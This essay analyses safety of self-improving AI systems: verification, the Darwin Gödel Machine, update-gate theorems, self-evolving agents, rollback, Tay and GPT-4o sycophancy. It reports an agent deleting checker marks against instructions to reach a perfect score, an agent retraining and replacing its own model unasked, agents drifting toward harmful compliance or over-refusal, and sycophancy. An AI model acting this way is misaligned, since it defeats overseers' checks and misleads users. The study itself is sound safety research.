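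Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the approach only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly which threats they are worried about. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules for building such a model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a coauthor of the position paper, treats these as the two most substantive published critiques.

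A commenter on Dickson's article replies that physicists do have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. The second point is much stronger. Equations for particles don't provide a usable model of a busy street, and a proof about the street would also require information about who is on it. Drones on sale today don't come with proofs that they can't crash, even though their makers know the relevant physics well. However, engineers can design a drone so that a small, separate program limits its speed, and then prove that the program does so.

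AI has made proofs much easier to write since Schmidhuber published his design. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems became able to prove difficult mathematical theorems, often in languages such as Lean, in which a small fixed program checks every step. People can accept a proof checked this way without trusting the system that wrote it. This weakens the objection that useful proofs are too hard to find, at least for software with a clear mathematical specification.

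Better proof writing does not make the specification or the world model correct. A flawless proof might show that a robot never exceeds walking pace when its detector reports a person, but the proof would not cover people the detector misses. Löb's theorem also applies no matter how good the proof writer is.

Testing therefore remains necessary, partly to check the assumptions behind a proof. Suppose a proof about the warehouse robot assumes that people enter aisle 4 on fewer than one night in 1,000. By the 3/p formula, supporting this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 nights without a visitor, or more than eight years, if the nights are independent. That is as slow as testing the robot itself, but the evidence is about the aisle, not the software, so it remains valid for every later version as long as the robot's own changes do not affect who enters the aisle. If the company starts cleaning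 at night, the guarantee fails for all versions.

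## The Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests each change instead

A Gödel machine may never find a proof that a rewrite is worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops the proof requirement and tests each rewrite on a set of programming tasks, which makes self-modification practical. But the test covers only those tasks, and a search that repeats it many times has many chances to find a rewrite that passes by luck or by a shortcut.

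### A program that edits its own code

The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some ordinary code that gives the model instructions and tools. The first agent has only two tools. One runs commands, and the other views files but can change a file only by overwriting all of it. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
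2. A second language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed, including the task's hidden tests, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt a further 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

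*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) analyzes the released logs and reports that some rounds address a general fault, such as an agent submitting no changes, instead of the failed task.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working offspring. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working offspring gets the weight

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

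An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5. With nine offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a new agent that solves 20%. Weak agents therefore keep a chance of becoming parents. This helped in the main run, where the ancestors of the best agent include two that scored lower than their parents.

The agents mostly improved their tools and working methods. One learned to replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Later ones made several attempts at a task and used another model to choose the best.

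### What the program cannot change

The language model has frozen weights, so only the code around it evolves. The agent also cannot change the benchmark, the scoring, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could in principle rewrite the program that trains its model, but they left this out because training is expensive.

The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies itself offline. Its agents work on stored tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits their access to other systems, and nobody used them for real software development. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which instead changes its own tools while working on a task.

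The archive also takes agents that got worse, so joining it is not the same as passing an update gate. The update gate comes at the end, when the researchers pick the agent with the highest score, and no step tests whether a change is safe.

### Scores, ablations and cost

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench, which consists of reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot, which consists of exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best later agent solved 50.0%. On a sample of 50 Polyglot tasks, the share rose from 14.0% to 38.0%.

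On the full Polyglot benchmark, however, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first agent did equally well on the sample and the full set, so the sample was not unusually easy. Part of the best agent's 38% probably came from luck or from a close fit with those 50 tasks. Some inflation is unavoidable when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose 80 agents each have an independent 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks. Their scores would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and the highest would typically be about 65%, even though no agent was better than the rest.

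Ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system, help show where the gains came from. The table gives the percentage of tasks the best agent solved. The Polyglot figures are from the sample.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
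| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

When the first agent made all the edits, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. Most of the improvement therefore came from trying many edits and keeping the good ones, and a smaller part from agents getting better at editing themselves. The released logs contain only one run of this ablation on each benchmark, so the exact split is uncertain. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

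The improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the code evolved on SWE-bench raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but the code evolved on Polyglot raised the Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. The Polyglot gain is too small to be much evidence of general improvement, although Zhang and colleagues count both results as such.

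One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly because testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost about $5.

### Where the successors stand

The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot with a newer, openly available model. Its first agent already scored well above the best agent from 2025, so better language models account for much of the progress. In this system, an agent can base an edit on several of its own attempts, or on an unrelated agent's attempt at the same task, instead of on one failure.

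*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists SWE-bench results for several related systems. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) went from 17% to 53%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a parent by how well its descendants perform, reached 56.7%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3%. These figures aren't a fair ranking because the systems used different models and different samples of tasks. Zhang and colleagues also thought that language models had probably been trained on SWE-bench tasks.

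*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces agents that can rewrite the procedure that suggests and makes improvements. The original system relies on a handwritten procedure to suggest improvements, and its design assumes that an agent that gets better at programming will also get better at modifying itself. Getting better at other work, such as writing poetry, does not teach an agent to edit its own code. The researchers applied hyperagents to several tasks, including reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. In the main experiments, the language model, the scoring and the choice of parents stayed fixed. The researchers say their results do not establish improvement that accelerates or continues without limit.

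### A perfect score for the wrong change

During the 2025 experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access. They monitored the changes and kept the whole archive, so they could trace a fault back to the edit that introduced it. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour. These precautions limited what an agent could do during the experiments, but they don't show how a released agent would behave.

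In a side experiment, the researchers used the same method to stop agents from inventing tool results. A language model sometimes writes that it ran a program's tests and they all passed, when it ran nothing. The agent's code marked every real use of a tool, and a separate checker looked for these marks in text the model had made up. The best possible score was 2.

One agent reached 1.67 by detecting and removing some of the invented results. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the marks, despite instructions to leave them alone. The checker then had nothing to find, even though the model could still invent results.

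Zhang and colleagues saw shortcuts like this more often when they did not hide the checker from the agents. Hiding it, as they had done here, did not prevent the problem, because the checker depended on marks made by code that the agent could edit. The agent must therefore be kept from editing the records that a scoring program reads, as well as the program itself.

The main experiments had a similar weakness, because the model that proposed improvements had access to the hidden tests. An agent could have ended up with stored answers to particular tasks. The researchers read through the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

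### How errors get through a repeated test

A safety test that rarely passes a harmful change can still be very likely to pass at least one during a long search. Suppose the test wrongly passes a harmful change 1% of the time. If the system proposes 300 harmful changes and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The chance that a harmful candidate gets through depends on how many there are. If only 8 of 80 candidates are harmful, the chance is about 8%.

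It also depends on the test missing each harmful change independently. Suppose the 300 harmful changes are all versions of the same idea, and the test either catches every version or misses every version. Then there is a 1% chance that all 300 get through and a 99% chance that none do. The average number that get through is three whether or not the misses are independent.

The assumption of a constant 1% is probably the most optimistic. A search that learns from test results moves towards whatever passes, including changes that exploit a weakness in the test. If the share of harmful changes that pass rises to 5%, 59 harmful changes are enough for a 95% chance that at least one gets through.

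Developers can reduce the risk in several ways:

- They can give candidates that pass a second, fresh test. If it also misses 1% of harmful changes, independently of the first, the chance that any of the 300 gets through both falls to 3%. If it misses half of the changes that got past the first test, the chance is still 78%. A fresh test also stops being fresh once the search has learned from its results, so developers have to keep writing new ones. AIDE², another system in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.
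- They can make the test stricter over time. If the chance of passing the nth harmful change is 1% divided by n², the chances add up to only about 1.6%, even over an endless series. But the hundredth change then needs a test that misses no more than one harmful change in a million. By the 3/p formula, demonstrating that would take about three million harmful examples, all of which the test catches.
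- They can set a total error budget, as some of the policies for medical devices do. A budget of 1% over 300 changes allows an error rate of 1 in 30,000 for each. This limit holds even if the results aren't independent, provided the developers really know the error rates.

The second and third methods also reject more good changes. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe candidates follow bell curves of the same width, with averages two standard deviations apart. A threshold that passes 1% of unsafe candidates passes 37% of safe ones. A threshold that passes only 1 in 30,000 unsafe candidates passes 2.3% of safe ones. Out of 300 safe improvements, the system would adopt about 7 with the stricter threshold, instead of 112.

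### Can a classifier guard an endless series of changes?

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026), this loss of good changes becomes the basis of an impossibility theorem. The theorem concerns classifiers, which look at some features of a candidate and label it safe or unsafe. Let δₙ be the chance that the update gate accepts the nth candidate if it is unsafe, and uₙ the chance that it accepts the candidate if it is safe. Scrivens wants the gate to meet two conditions:

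- The sum of all δₙ is finite, which leaves a chance that no unsafe change ever gets through.
- The sum of all uₙ is infinite, so the system never stops improving.

The proof starts from a known inequality, uₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β, where β is between 0 and 1 and C depends on how much the safe and unsafe candidates overlap. If C = 2, β = 0.75 and δₙ = 0.01/n², then uₙ ≤ 0.063/n^1.5, and these limits add up to about 0.17. Even if every candidate in an endless series were safe, the gate would accept fewer than one on average.

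The theorem assumes that wherever the classifier might see a safe candidate, it might also see an unsafe one with the same features. It also assumes that the safe and unsafe groups don't change over time, that candidates differ by continuous numerical changes, and that δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. Scrivens acknowledges that the last assumption matters. If δₙ falls more slowly, its sum can still be finite, as with 1/(n ln² n), and the best possible classifier might then meet both conditions.

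A second result covers any finite number of changes. If the averages are one standard deviation apart and the budget allows one unsafe acceptance on average, the best classifier accepts at most about 9 of 100 safe candidates, or about 87 of a million. Scrivens acknowledges that a classifier may be good enough for runs of up to about 100 changes with a generous budget. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds would fall within that range.

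Scrivens's alternative to a classifier starts from a version that somebody has already verified as safe. Suppose a robot controlled by this version stays at least a distance m from every obstacle, and changing the controller's parameters by one unit moves the robot's path by at most L. Any version within m/L of the original then also avoids the obstacles. In one experiment, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so the gate accepted changes smaller than 0.0073. When the system reaches this limit, somebody has to verify the new version before the system can go further. The reasoning is similar to SafeOpt's, which also works outwards from a known safe setting.

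### What the experiments show

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), a controller with 240 parameters steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. None of the 18 classifier setups met the two conditions. One accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Another ended up rejecting every change. The distance rule accepted all 500 changes, and none of them were unsafe.

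The comparison favours the distance rule, because its changes were about 30 times smaller than those the classifiers judged. Scrivens calculates that the rule would have accepted fewer than one in a million of the larger changes. The classifiers also mostly used thresholds that did not get stricter over time. Any constant error rate above zero adds up to infinity over an endless series of changes, so those classifiers would have failed the first condition even if they had been much more accurate.

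The distance rule accepts or rejects candidates, as a classifier does, so I also doubt that the important difference is between classification and verification. The rule succeeds because it can recognise a region that contains only safe candidates, whereas the theorem assumes that no such region exists in a classifier's inputs. Some classifiers in the experiments received all 240 parameters and could in principle have used the same region, but they lacked the verified starting point and the value of L.

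The evidence is weaker for language models. Scrivens trained about 1.3 million added parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters in total. Of 200 training steps, 158 passed the distance rule, and the other 42 passed a test with 10 adversarial prompts. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 steps that reached the test failed it. The final model scored 0.98 on this test and did not count as safe.

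Scrivens had to estimate L at this scale by making small changes to the model and measuring their effects, then applying a safety factor of five. Scrivens says the claim of zero unsafe acceptances therefore holds only if the estimate is at least as large as the true value, and calls calculating a provable value the key open problem. In one of five runs with a simulated robot arm and obstacles, the rule accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks, which the proof rules out if m and L are correct.

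Neither the theorem nor the distance rule applies directly to the Darwin Gödel Machine, because it changes code. Changing one word can turn "delete if old" into "delete if new", so code has no useful equivalent of L, and the theorem's assumption of continuous changes fails. The simpler problem of repeated testing still applies, as it does to any gate that sometimes accepts a harmful candidate.

### Tests for a search without an end

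A fixed set of tests may also become less relevant as a system changes. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) discusses systems that keep producing things that are both new and learnable. In the paper, "new" means that however much an observer has seen, the system will later produce something the observer finds harder to predict. "Learnable" means that seeing more of the system's past output makes its future output easier to predict.

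Sheth and colleagues conclude that a test or guarantee of such a system's alignment goes out of date as the system evolves. They define safety as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks as these appear, because developers can't list every possible error in advance. Their conclusion seems right for tests of a particular version, but less convincing for limits on what any version may do, such as the delivery robot's speed cap.

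The Darwin Gödel Machine is only partly open-ended, because a fixed score guides its search. Its archive also makes it easier to trace a result to its cause, another problem that Sheth and colleagues raise, but only if somebody has time to examine the archive.

Sheth and colleagues argue that a system cannot be fast, novel and safe at once. They do not measure this trade-off, but review time illustrates it. The 2025 system produced 80 agents in two weeks, or about six a day, and a person could read that many code changes. If a faster system produced 80 an hour, the developers would have to slow it down, restrict the kinds of changes it could make, or rely on automatic tests.

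## Language-model agents that learn from their own experience

The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to evolve a better coding agent. An agent can also change itself within minutes by saving a lesson from one task and reading it before the next. This works with frozen weights, and nobody has to test the new behaviour. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents can become less safe this way, even if every task they learned from was harmless.

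### How an agent with frozen weights changes

A language model's output depends on its weights and on the text it receives, so a system can change its behaviour by changing only the text. An agent that learns from experience does this in four steps:

1. It carries out a task and receives feedback, such as whether a booking went through.
2. It condenses the record of the task into a short lesson, for example "choose the date before the destination, or the form clears itself".
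3. It stores the lesson in a memory outside the model.
4. When a new task arrives, it searches the memory for relevant lessons and adds them to the text that the model reads.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the last step as

y = π([x; M(x)]),

where x is the new task, M(x) is the set of lessons retrieved for it, π is the model with its frozen weights, and y is the output. The model stays the same, but the same request can lead to a different action once the memory has grown.

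In offline evolution, developers build a language-model agent's memory from stored tasks and freeze it before release, while in online evolution the agent keeps adding lessons to its memory during use.

### Harmless practice, then harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues tested offline and online evolution on seven models, using only harmless tasks for learning. For offline evolution they used Agent Workflow Memory, which extracted reusable procedures from 812 tasks on WebArena, a set of realistic practice websites. For online evolution they used ReasoningBank, which drew lessons from the agent's successes and failures as it worked through 106 tasks on WebArena's forum site. In both settings the agent retrieved three stored items at each step.

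The researchers then tested the agents on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful requests, in categories such as fake identities and fraudulent clicking, for agents that use a web browser. The attack success rate is the percentage of these requests that the agent carries out. The last column of the table comes from a control experiment in which agents read longer instructions instead of lessons.

| Model | Before learning | After offline evolution | After online evolution | Longer instructions, no lessons |
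|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 50 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 23 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 61 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 53 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 77 | 79 | 68 |

The other two models, both from the Qwen3 family, started at 62% and reached 73% and 76% after offline evolution. Rates also rose for all seven models on two further tests, one with 657 web cases and one with 269 hazardous household instructions.

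The consistency of these results is better evidence than any single figure. Claude's rise from 17% to 23% is a difference of only six requests, which could easily be chance. But if learning had no effect and a rise was as likely as a fall, all seven models would get worse on BrowserART in only about one in 128 experiments. That calculation favors the conclusion by treating the models as independent, even though they all faced the same requests.

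The results don't show whether online or offline evolution is riskier. The two frameworks stored different kinds of lessons, learned from different numbers of web tasks, and ran the models with different amounts of randomness. In the household tests, though, both frameworks learned from the same 269 harmless tasks. GPT-4o's rate rose from 21.2% to 29.0% offline and 27.9% online, and Claude's rose from 30.1% to 39.0% offline and 36.8% online.

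### Is it just the longer text?

Long inputs can make a language model less reliable, so the lessons might have done harm just by making the input longer. To test this, Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons and lengthened the agent's standing instructions by the lessons' average length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the BrowserART requests and Claude 17%, almost the same as before learning.

Length alone therefore seems a poor explanation. However, the extra text in the control, which GPT-4o wrote, included clarifications and constraints that may have made the agents more careful. If the added length made them less safe and the constraints made them safer, the two effects could have cancelled out. A comparison with irrelevant text of the same length would help to separate them.

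The researchers also traced how strongly each part of the input influenced the output inside three Qwen models. The lessons kept their influence in the later layers, while the extra instructions lost much of theirs. This supports the view that the content of the lessons matters.

### Lessons about acting

Zhao and colleagues argue that harmless tasks teach an agent how to act but not when to refuse. Every task in the learning phase was worth finishing, so the agent's memory filled with ways to complete tasks.

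In one household example, the agent is asked to pour water from a mug onto an alarm clock and switch the clock on. It retrieves lessons about focusing on the main goal and locating an object before using it. These lessons are sensible for switching on a lamp, but here they help the agent do something dangerous.

Three annotators examined cases in which the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and chose one main cause for each. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, 50% of the cases involved general procedures, such as opening something and then placing an object in it. Another 45% involved actions that are harmless in some settings and hazardous in others, such as lighting a flame. In the other 5%, the lessons had mainly helped the agent produce output in the right format. The percentages for some models are based on few cases, perhaps as few as 11 for Claude.

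The formatting cases make the results harder to interpret, because an agent that tries to do something harmful and fails counts as safe. If learning makes the agent more competent, its attack success rate can rise even though it is no more willing to do harm. This was a minor factor on BrowserART, but formatting accounted for 38.9% of Claude's cases in the household tests. The harm to users is the same either way, but developers may need a different remedy, because in these cases the agent lacked the judgement to refuse even before it learned.

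Retrieving more lessons also made the agents less safe. In the household tests, agents that retrieved seven or nine lessons at a time did consistently worse than those that retrieved one or three. Each lesson was harmless by itself, so a filter that inspects lessons one at a time could approve all of them and miss the problem.

### No recovery, and too many refusals

During online evolution, Zhao and colleagues repeated the safety tests after every 10 web tasks and every 20 household tasks. Attack success rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's attack success rate rose from about 52% to over 55% on the 657-case test. Although this rise is small, and chance alone can easily move a single measurement by two points, the rate never fell back to its starting level.

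The agents' tendency to refuse was unlikely to recover, because they kept learning from tasks in which acting was right, so refusing was never rewarded.

The researchers next mixed in lessons from 50 harmful tasks, varying whether the stored examples showed the agent carrying out the request, refusing it, or both. Examples of successful harmful actions raised attack success further. Examples of refusals largely prevented the rise, even when the memory also held harmful examples.

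But the agents with stored refusals completed fewer harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as over-refusal, in which an agent turns down acceptable requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, an agent that has stored a refusal to log in as somebody else might also refuse to help a user switch between their own accounts. Storing refusals therefore makes the agent more cautious and less useful, without teaching it to tell harmful requests from acceptable ones.

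There are several other limits to the study:

- GPT-4o graded all the safety tests and was also one of the models under test. Zhao and colleagues say that this kind of grading agrees closely with human judgement. A constant bias would mostly cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but not if learning changed how the agents wrote their answers and the grader responded to the style.
- The tests used simulated websites and homes, with requests that were openly harmful. They say less about an agent that causes an accident while doing ordinary work.
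- Even 800 steps is short compared with years of use.
- All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at ignoring inappropriate lessons.

### Misevolution beyond memory

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao and colleagues called this general problem "misevolution" and examined changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that safety declined with all four kinds of change. Most of the evidence comes from text and code. The exception is SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen. Its rate of unsafe task completion rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

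A tool that an agent writes can cause harm later even if the agent has learned nothing wrong from its experience. Suppose an agent writes a script that shares a file through a public link so that a user can send out party invitations. The script works, but if the agent later uses it for a payroll file, the file will leak. Similarly, a workflow can become unsafe if the agent drops a review step that rarely changed the result, since the step may have been there for those rare cases.

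The model can change through training on user feedback, or through an agent that has access to its own weights. In September 2026, the security company Irregular reported in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* that a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced its own model without being told to.

Shao and colleagues covered more kinds of change, while Zhao and colleagues did more to find the cause of one kind. Both studies suggest that an agent can become less safe without an attacker. The usual defences against attack are therefore insufficient, because a filter for malicious input does not help when the input is harmless. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* treats it as an open question whether an agent can keep a safety property through repeated updates with no human involvement.

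### Better on average, much worse on some paths

Copies of an agent that work on different tasks will store different lessons, so an average score over many copies can hide serious failures. Suppose learning raises the scores of 90 copies by 1 point each and lowers the scores of 10 others by 5 points each. The average rises by 0.4 points, but one user in ten now has a much worse agent.

In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of this kind in simulated financial trading. Their benchmark contains 1,800 task sequences. In each sequence, an agent can update its stored memories or skills five times while its model stays fixed. In some sequences, the agent practises on one type of market twice and then on three other types. The researchers test it on the first type before and after it practises on the other three.

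One method, SkillOpt, finished on average 0.55 points above an agent that stored nothing. Its performance on the earlier market type declined in 20.8% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the other agent, but its declines were larger. In the worst 10% of cases, SkillOpt's performance fell by an average of 12.7 points, compared with 7.5 for the agent that stored nothing.

The agent without a memory had no lessons to forget, so its declines show how much results vary by chance. Another method, SkillBoost, gained more on average and lost only 5.8 points in its worst 10% of cases, which suggests that better learning doesn't have to cause larger losses.

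These scores measure trading ability, not safety, but averaging would cause the same problem in a safety test. A company that reports one attack success rate for a thousand personal assistants may overlook the few that have learned something especially dangerous. It would need to test copies with different histories and report the worst results as well as the average.

### How long a safety check lasts

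In a June 2026 survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues argue that a guarantee "binds only" the agent's architecture at the time of verification. This architecture includes the program that controls the agent's workflow and the rules by which the agent changes itself. If the agent rewrites either one, the old guarantee no longer applies.

The same reasoning applies to memory when a safety property depends on what the agent has stored. Suppose an agent has 60 lessons and retrieves three at a time, which gives 34,220 possible sets. Adding one lesson creates another 1,770 sets that no earlier test covered. Most will never come up, and most are probably harmless. But developers who tested only the new lesson by itself would learn little about how it works in combination with the others.

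Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong. Saving a note about a user's lunch break probably wouldn't invalidate every safety check on an agent. Limits that the agent can't change still hold, such as a bank rule that blocks any transfer above £100 from the agent's account.

Other checks depend on only part of the system. A test showing that a file-reading tool can't delete anything stays valid after the agent stores a new lesson, as long as the tool and its permissions stay the same. But the new lesson may invalidate a test showing that the agent refuses to read private files. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends recording which components and permissions each assessment relies on, so that a later change triggers new checks of the assumptions it affects.

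This takes less work than repeating every test, but it requires knowing the dependencies. These are fairly clear for a permission but much less so for a language model's tendency to refuse, because any text in the model's input might affect that tendency.

### Checking every change

If a check covers only one version of an agent, one response is to check each update before the agent keeps it. *DoppelVet* (2026) describes a system that does this by comparing updates, because an agent's own verifier can fail to distinguish between two updates that differ in safety. In a test with ten rounds of updates, the system reduced the share of runs in which safety degraded at some point from 30.39% to 0.43%, and no run ended in a degraded state.

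This is the best result among the methods discussed here, although it comes from the system's own developers. Ten rounds is also a short test for an agent that might store several lessons a day. If the risk stayed the same and each block of ten rounds was independent, about 35% of runs would degrade within 1,000 rounds.

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026), the base model stays frozen, and the agent can modify only a small added component and the software around the model. Each change must pass an update gate that issues a certificate, and each change counts against a fixed budget for how much error the checks may allow. On 52 programming tasks, the additions raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another.

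Sengupta notes that such gates can only select among behaviours the frozen model already produces. This limits how far the agent can improve but offers little assurance of safety, since the models in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues were also frozen and could already carry out harmful requests.

A strict guarantee for every update also needs a great deal of test data. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, derive a rule for accepting changes to the software and stored text around a frozen model. With T rounds of updates, up to K candidates in each round, and m new test tasks per round, the gate accepts a candidate only if its measured improvement is greater than

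√(2 ln(KT/δ)/m).

The chance that the gate ever accepts a candidate that is worse on average is then at most δ. For 100 updates with one candidate each and δ = 5%, a candidate that scores 5 percentage points better in testing needs about 6,100 test tasks to be accepted. An agent that stores a lesson after every task would have to complete thousands of test tasks for each real one. The rule is cautious, and other methods may need fewer tests, but a gap this large is a serious obstacle.

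The test tasks also have to be new each time, as in any search that learns from its test results. Even then, a better average score does not prove that the agent has kept all its earlier abilities.

In the trading benchmark, stricter acceptance rules reduced harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. The internal tests agreed with later independent tests only about 56% of the time, with or without the stricter rules. Lin, Liu and colleagues conclude that the stricter rules helped mainly because fewer updates were accepted, since they did not make the selection of good updates more accurate.

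For agents that can change their own tests, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* suggests scoring a fixed set of candidates with the old and new tests, then comparing both sets of scores with a reference that the agent can't alter. This would show which decisions changed and whether the new tests are more accurate or just more lenient.

### What rollback can and cannot undo

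Rollback restores an earlier version when an update turns out to be bad. It suits agents with frozen weights because what they learn is stored outside the model. An operator can return to the version the developers tested by deleting everything the agent has learned and restoring its original tools and workflow.

The operator would rather undo the damage and keep the useful lessons, but this is hard. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the damage often came from a combination of lessons that were harmless on their own, so there was no single bad lesson to remove. Restoring last week's memory discards the good lessons learned since then, and it helps only if last week's version was safe.

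An agent's bad lesson may spread before anyone notices it. Suppose an agent wrongly notes on Monday that one supplier's invoices don't need a second approval. On Tuesday it turns the note into a rule for all regular suppliers, and on Wednesday it writes the rule into a payment script. A second agent then copies the script. Deleting the original note would not remove the rule, the script or the copy.

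Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing such later copies and derived rules. Most of the work they reviewed tries to keep bad information out, control when an agent retrieves it, or limit the immediate damage. They point out that blocking one harmful action doesn't prove that its cause is gone. To show that a repair worked, researchers would have to let the agent resume learning and check that the problem doesn't return.

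After a rollback that empties its memory, an agent would probably become less safe again if it went back to the same kind of tasks, because safety declined soon after learning began in the online experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Rollback gives the operator time to change what the agent learns from or how it uses its lessons, but the operator still has to make those changes.

Rolling back an agent often cannot undo its effects on the outside world. Wei and colleagues write that rollback "covers only effects within its recovery model", meaning the changes that its designers arranged to reverse. A code repository can be restored to an earlier version along with the agent, but a sent email or a leaked password cannot be taken back, and a payment may be impossible to recover.

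Operators can make rollback more useful by recording where each lesson came from and what the agent later derived from it. They can also delay actions that are hard to reverse. If an agent makes 50 payments a day and the operator discovers a bad rule after a week, the operator has 350 payments to examine. Holding each payment for a day would let the operator cancel the most recent 50, but the other 300 would already have gone out.

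## Chatbots and coding assistants that learn from their users

A company that runs a chatbot can use feedback from millions of people to change the model's weights, not just the notes the model reads. The time between a user's reaction and the resulting change varies widely. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up new behaviour within hours in 2016. OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT users in an April 2025 update, when it was releasing a major update every two or three months. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains models on live use and can release new versions several times a day.

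### Tay on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had trained Tay's language on anonymised public data, and that Tay would record conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Microsoft expected Tay to get smarter the more people talked to it. The company seems never to have published how this worked, so it is unclear whether users' messages changed Tay's parameters or only a store of phrases it drew on.

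Within hours, Tay was parroting racist and political remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The remarks it produced itself are better evidence that users had altered its behaviour than the parroting is, because a program can repeat a sentence without changing.

Tay tweeted more than 96,000 times before Microsoft suspended its account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Even over two full days, that averages about one tweet every two seconds, far too fast for anyone to read them all before they appeared. By Friday, Tay was offline and Microsoft had apologised (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

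Microsoft says in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that it had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. It blames a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" that exploited a vulnerability, and calls its failure to foresee the attack a critical oversight. The post does not describe the vulnerability, though a spokesperson told eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". Madhumita Murgia of The Telegraph predicted that Microsoft would present the affair as a well-meaning experiment and start a debate about hateful Twitter users, but she considered the technology the bigger problem.

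Both explanations can be true. But hostile users are common on Twitter, so a safety claim for a public chatbot has to cover them. Microsoft also argues that developers can't predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public. That applies to any chatbot, but one that changes within hours can repeat a mistake thousands of times before its makers understand it.

### The GPT-4o update

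On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it flattered them and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

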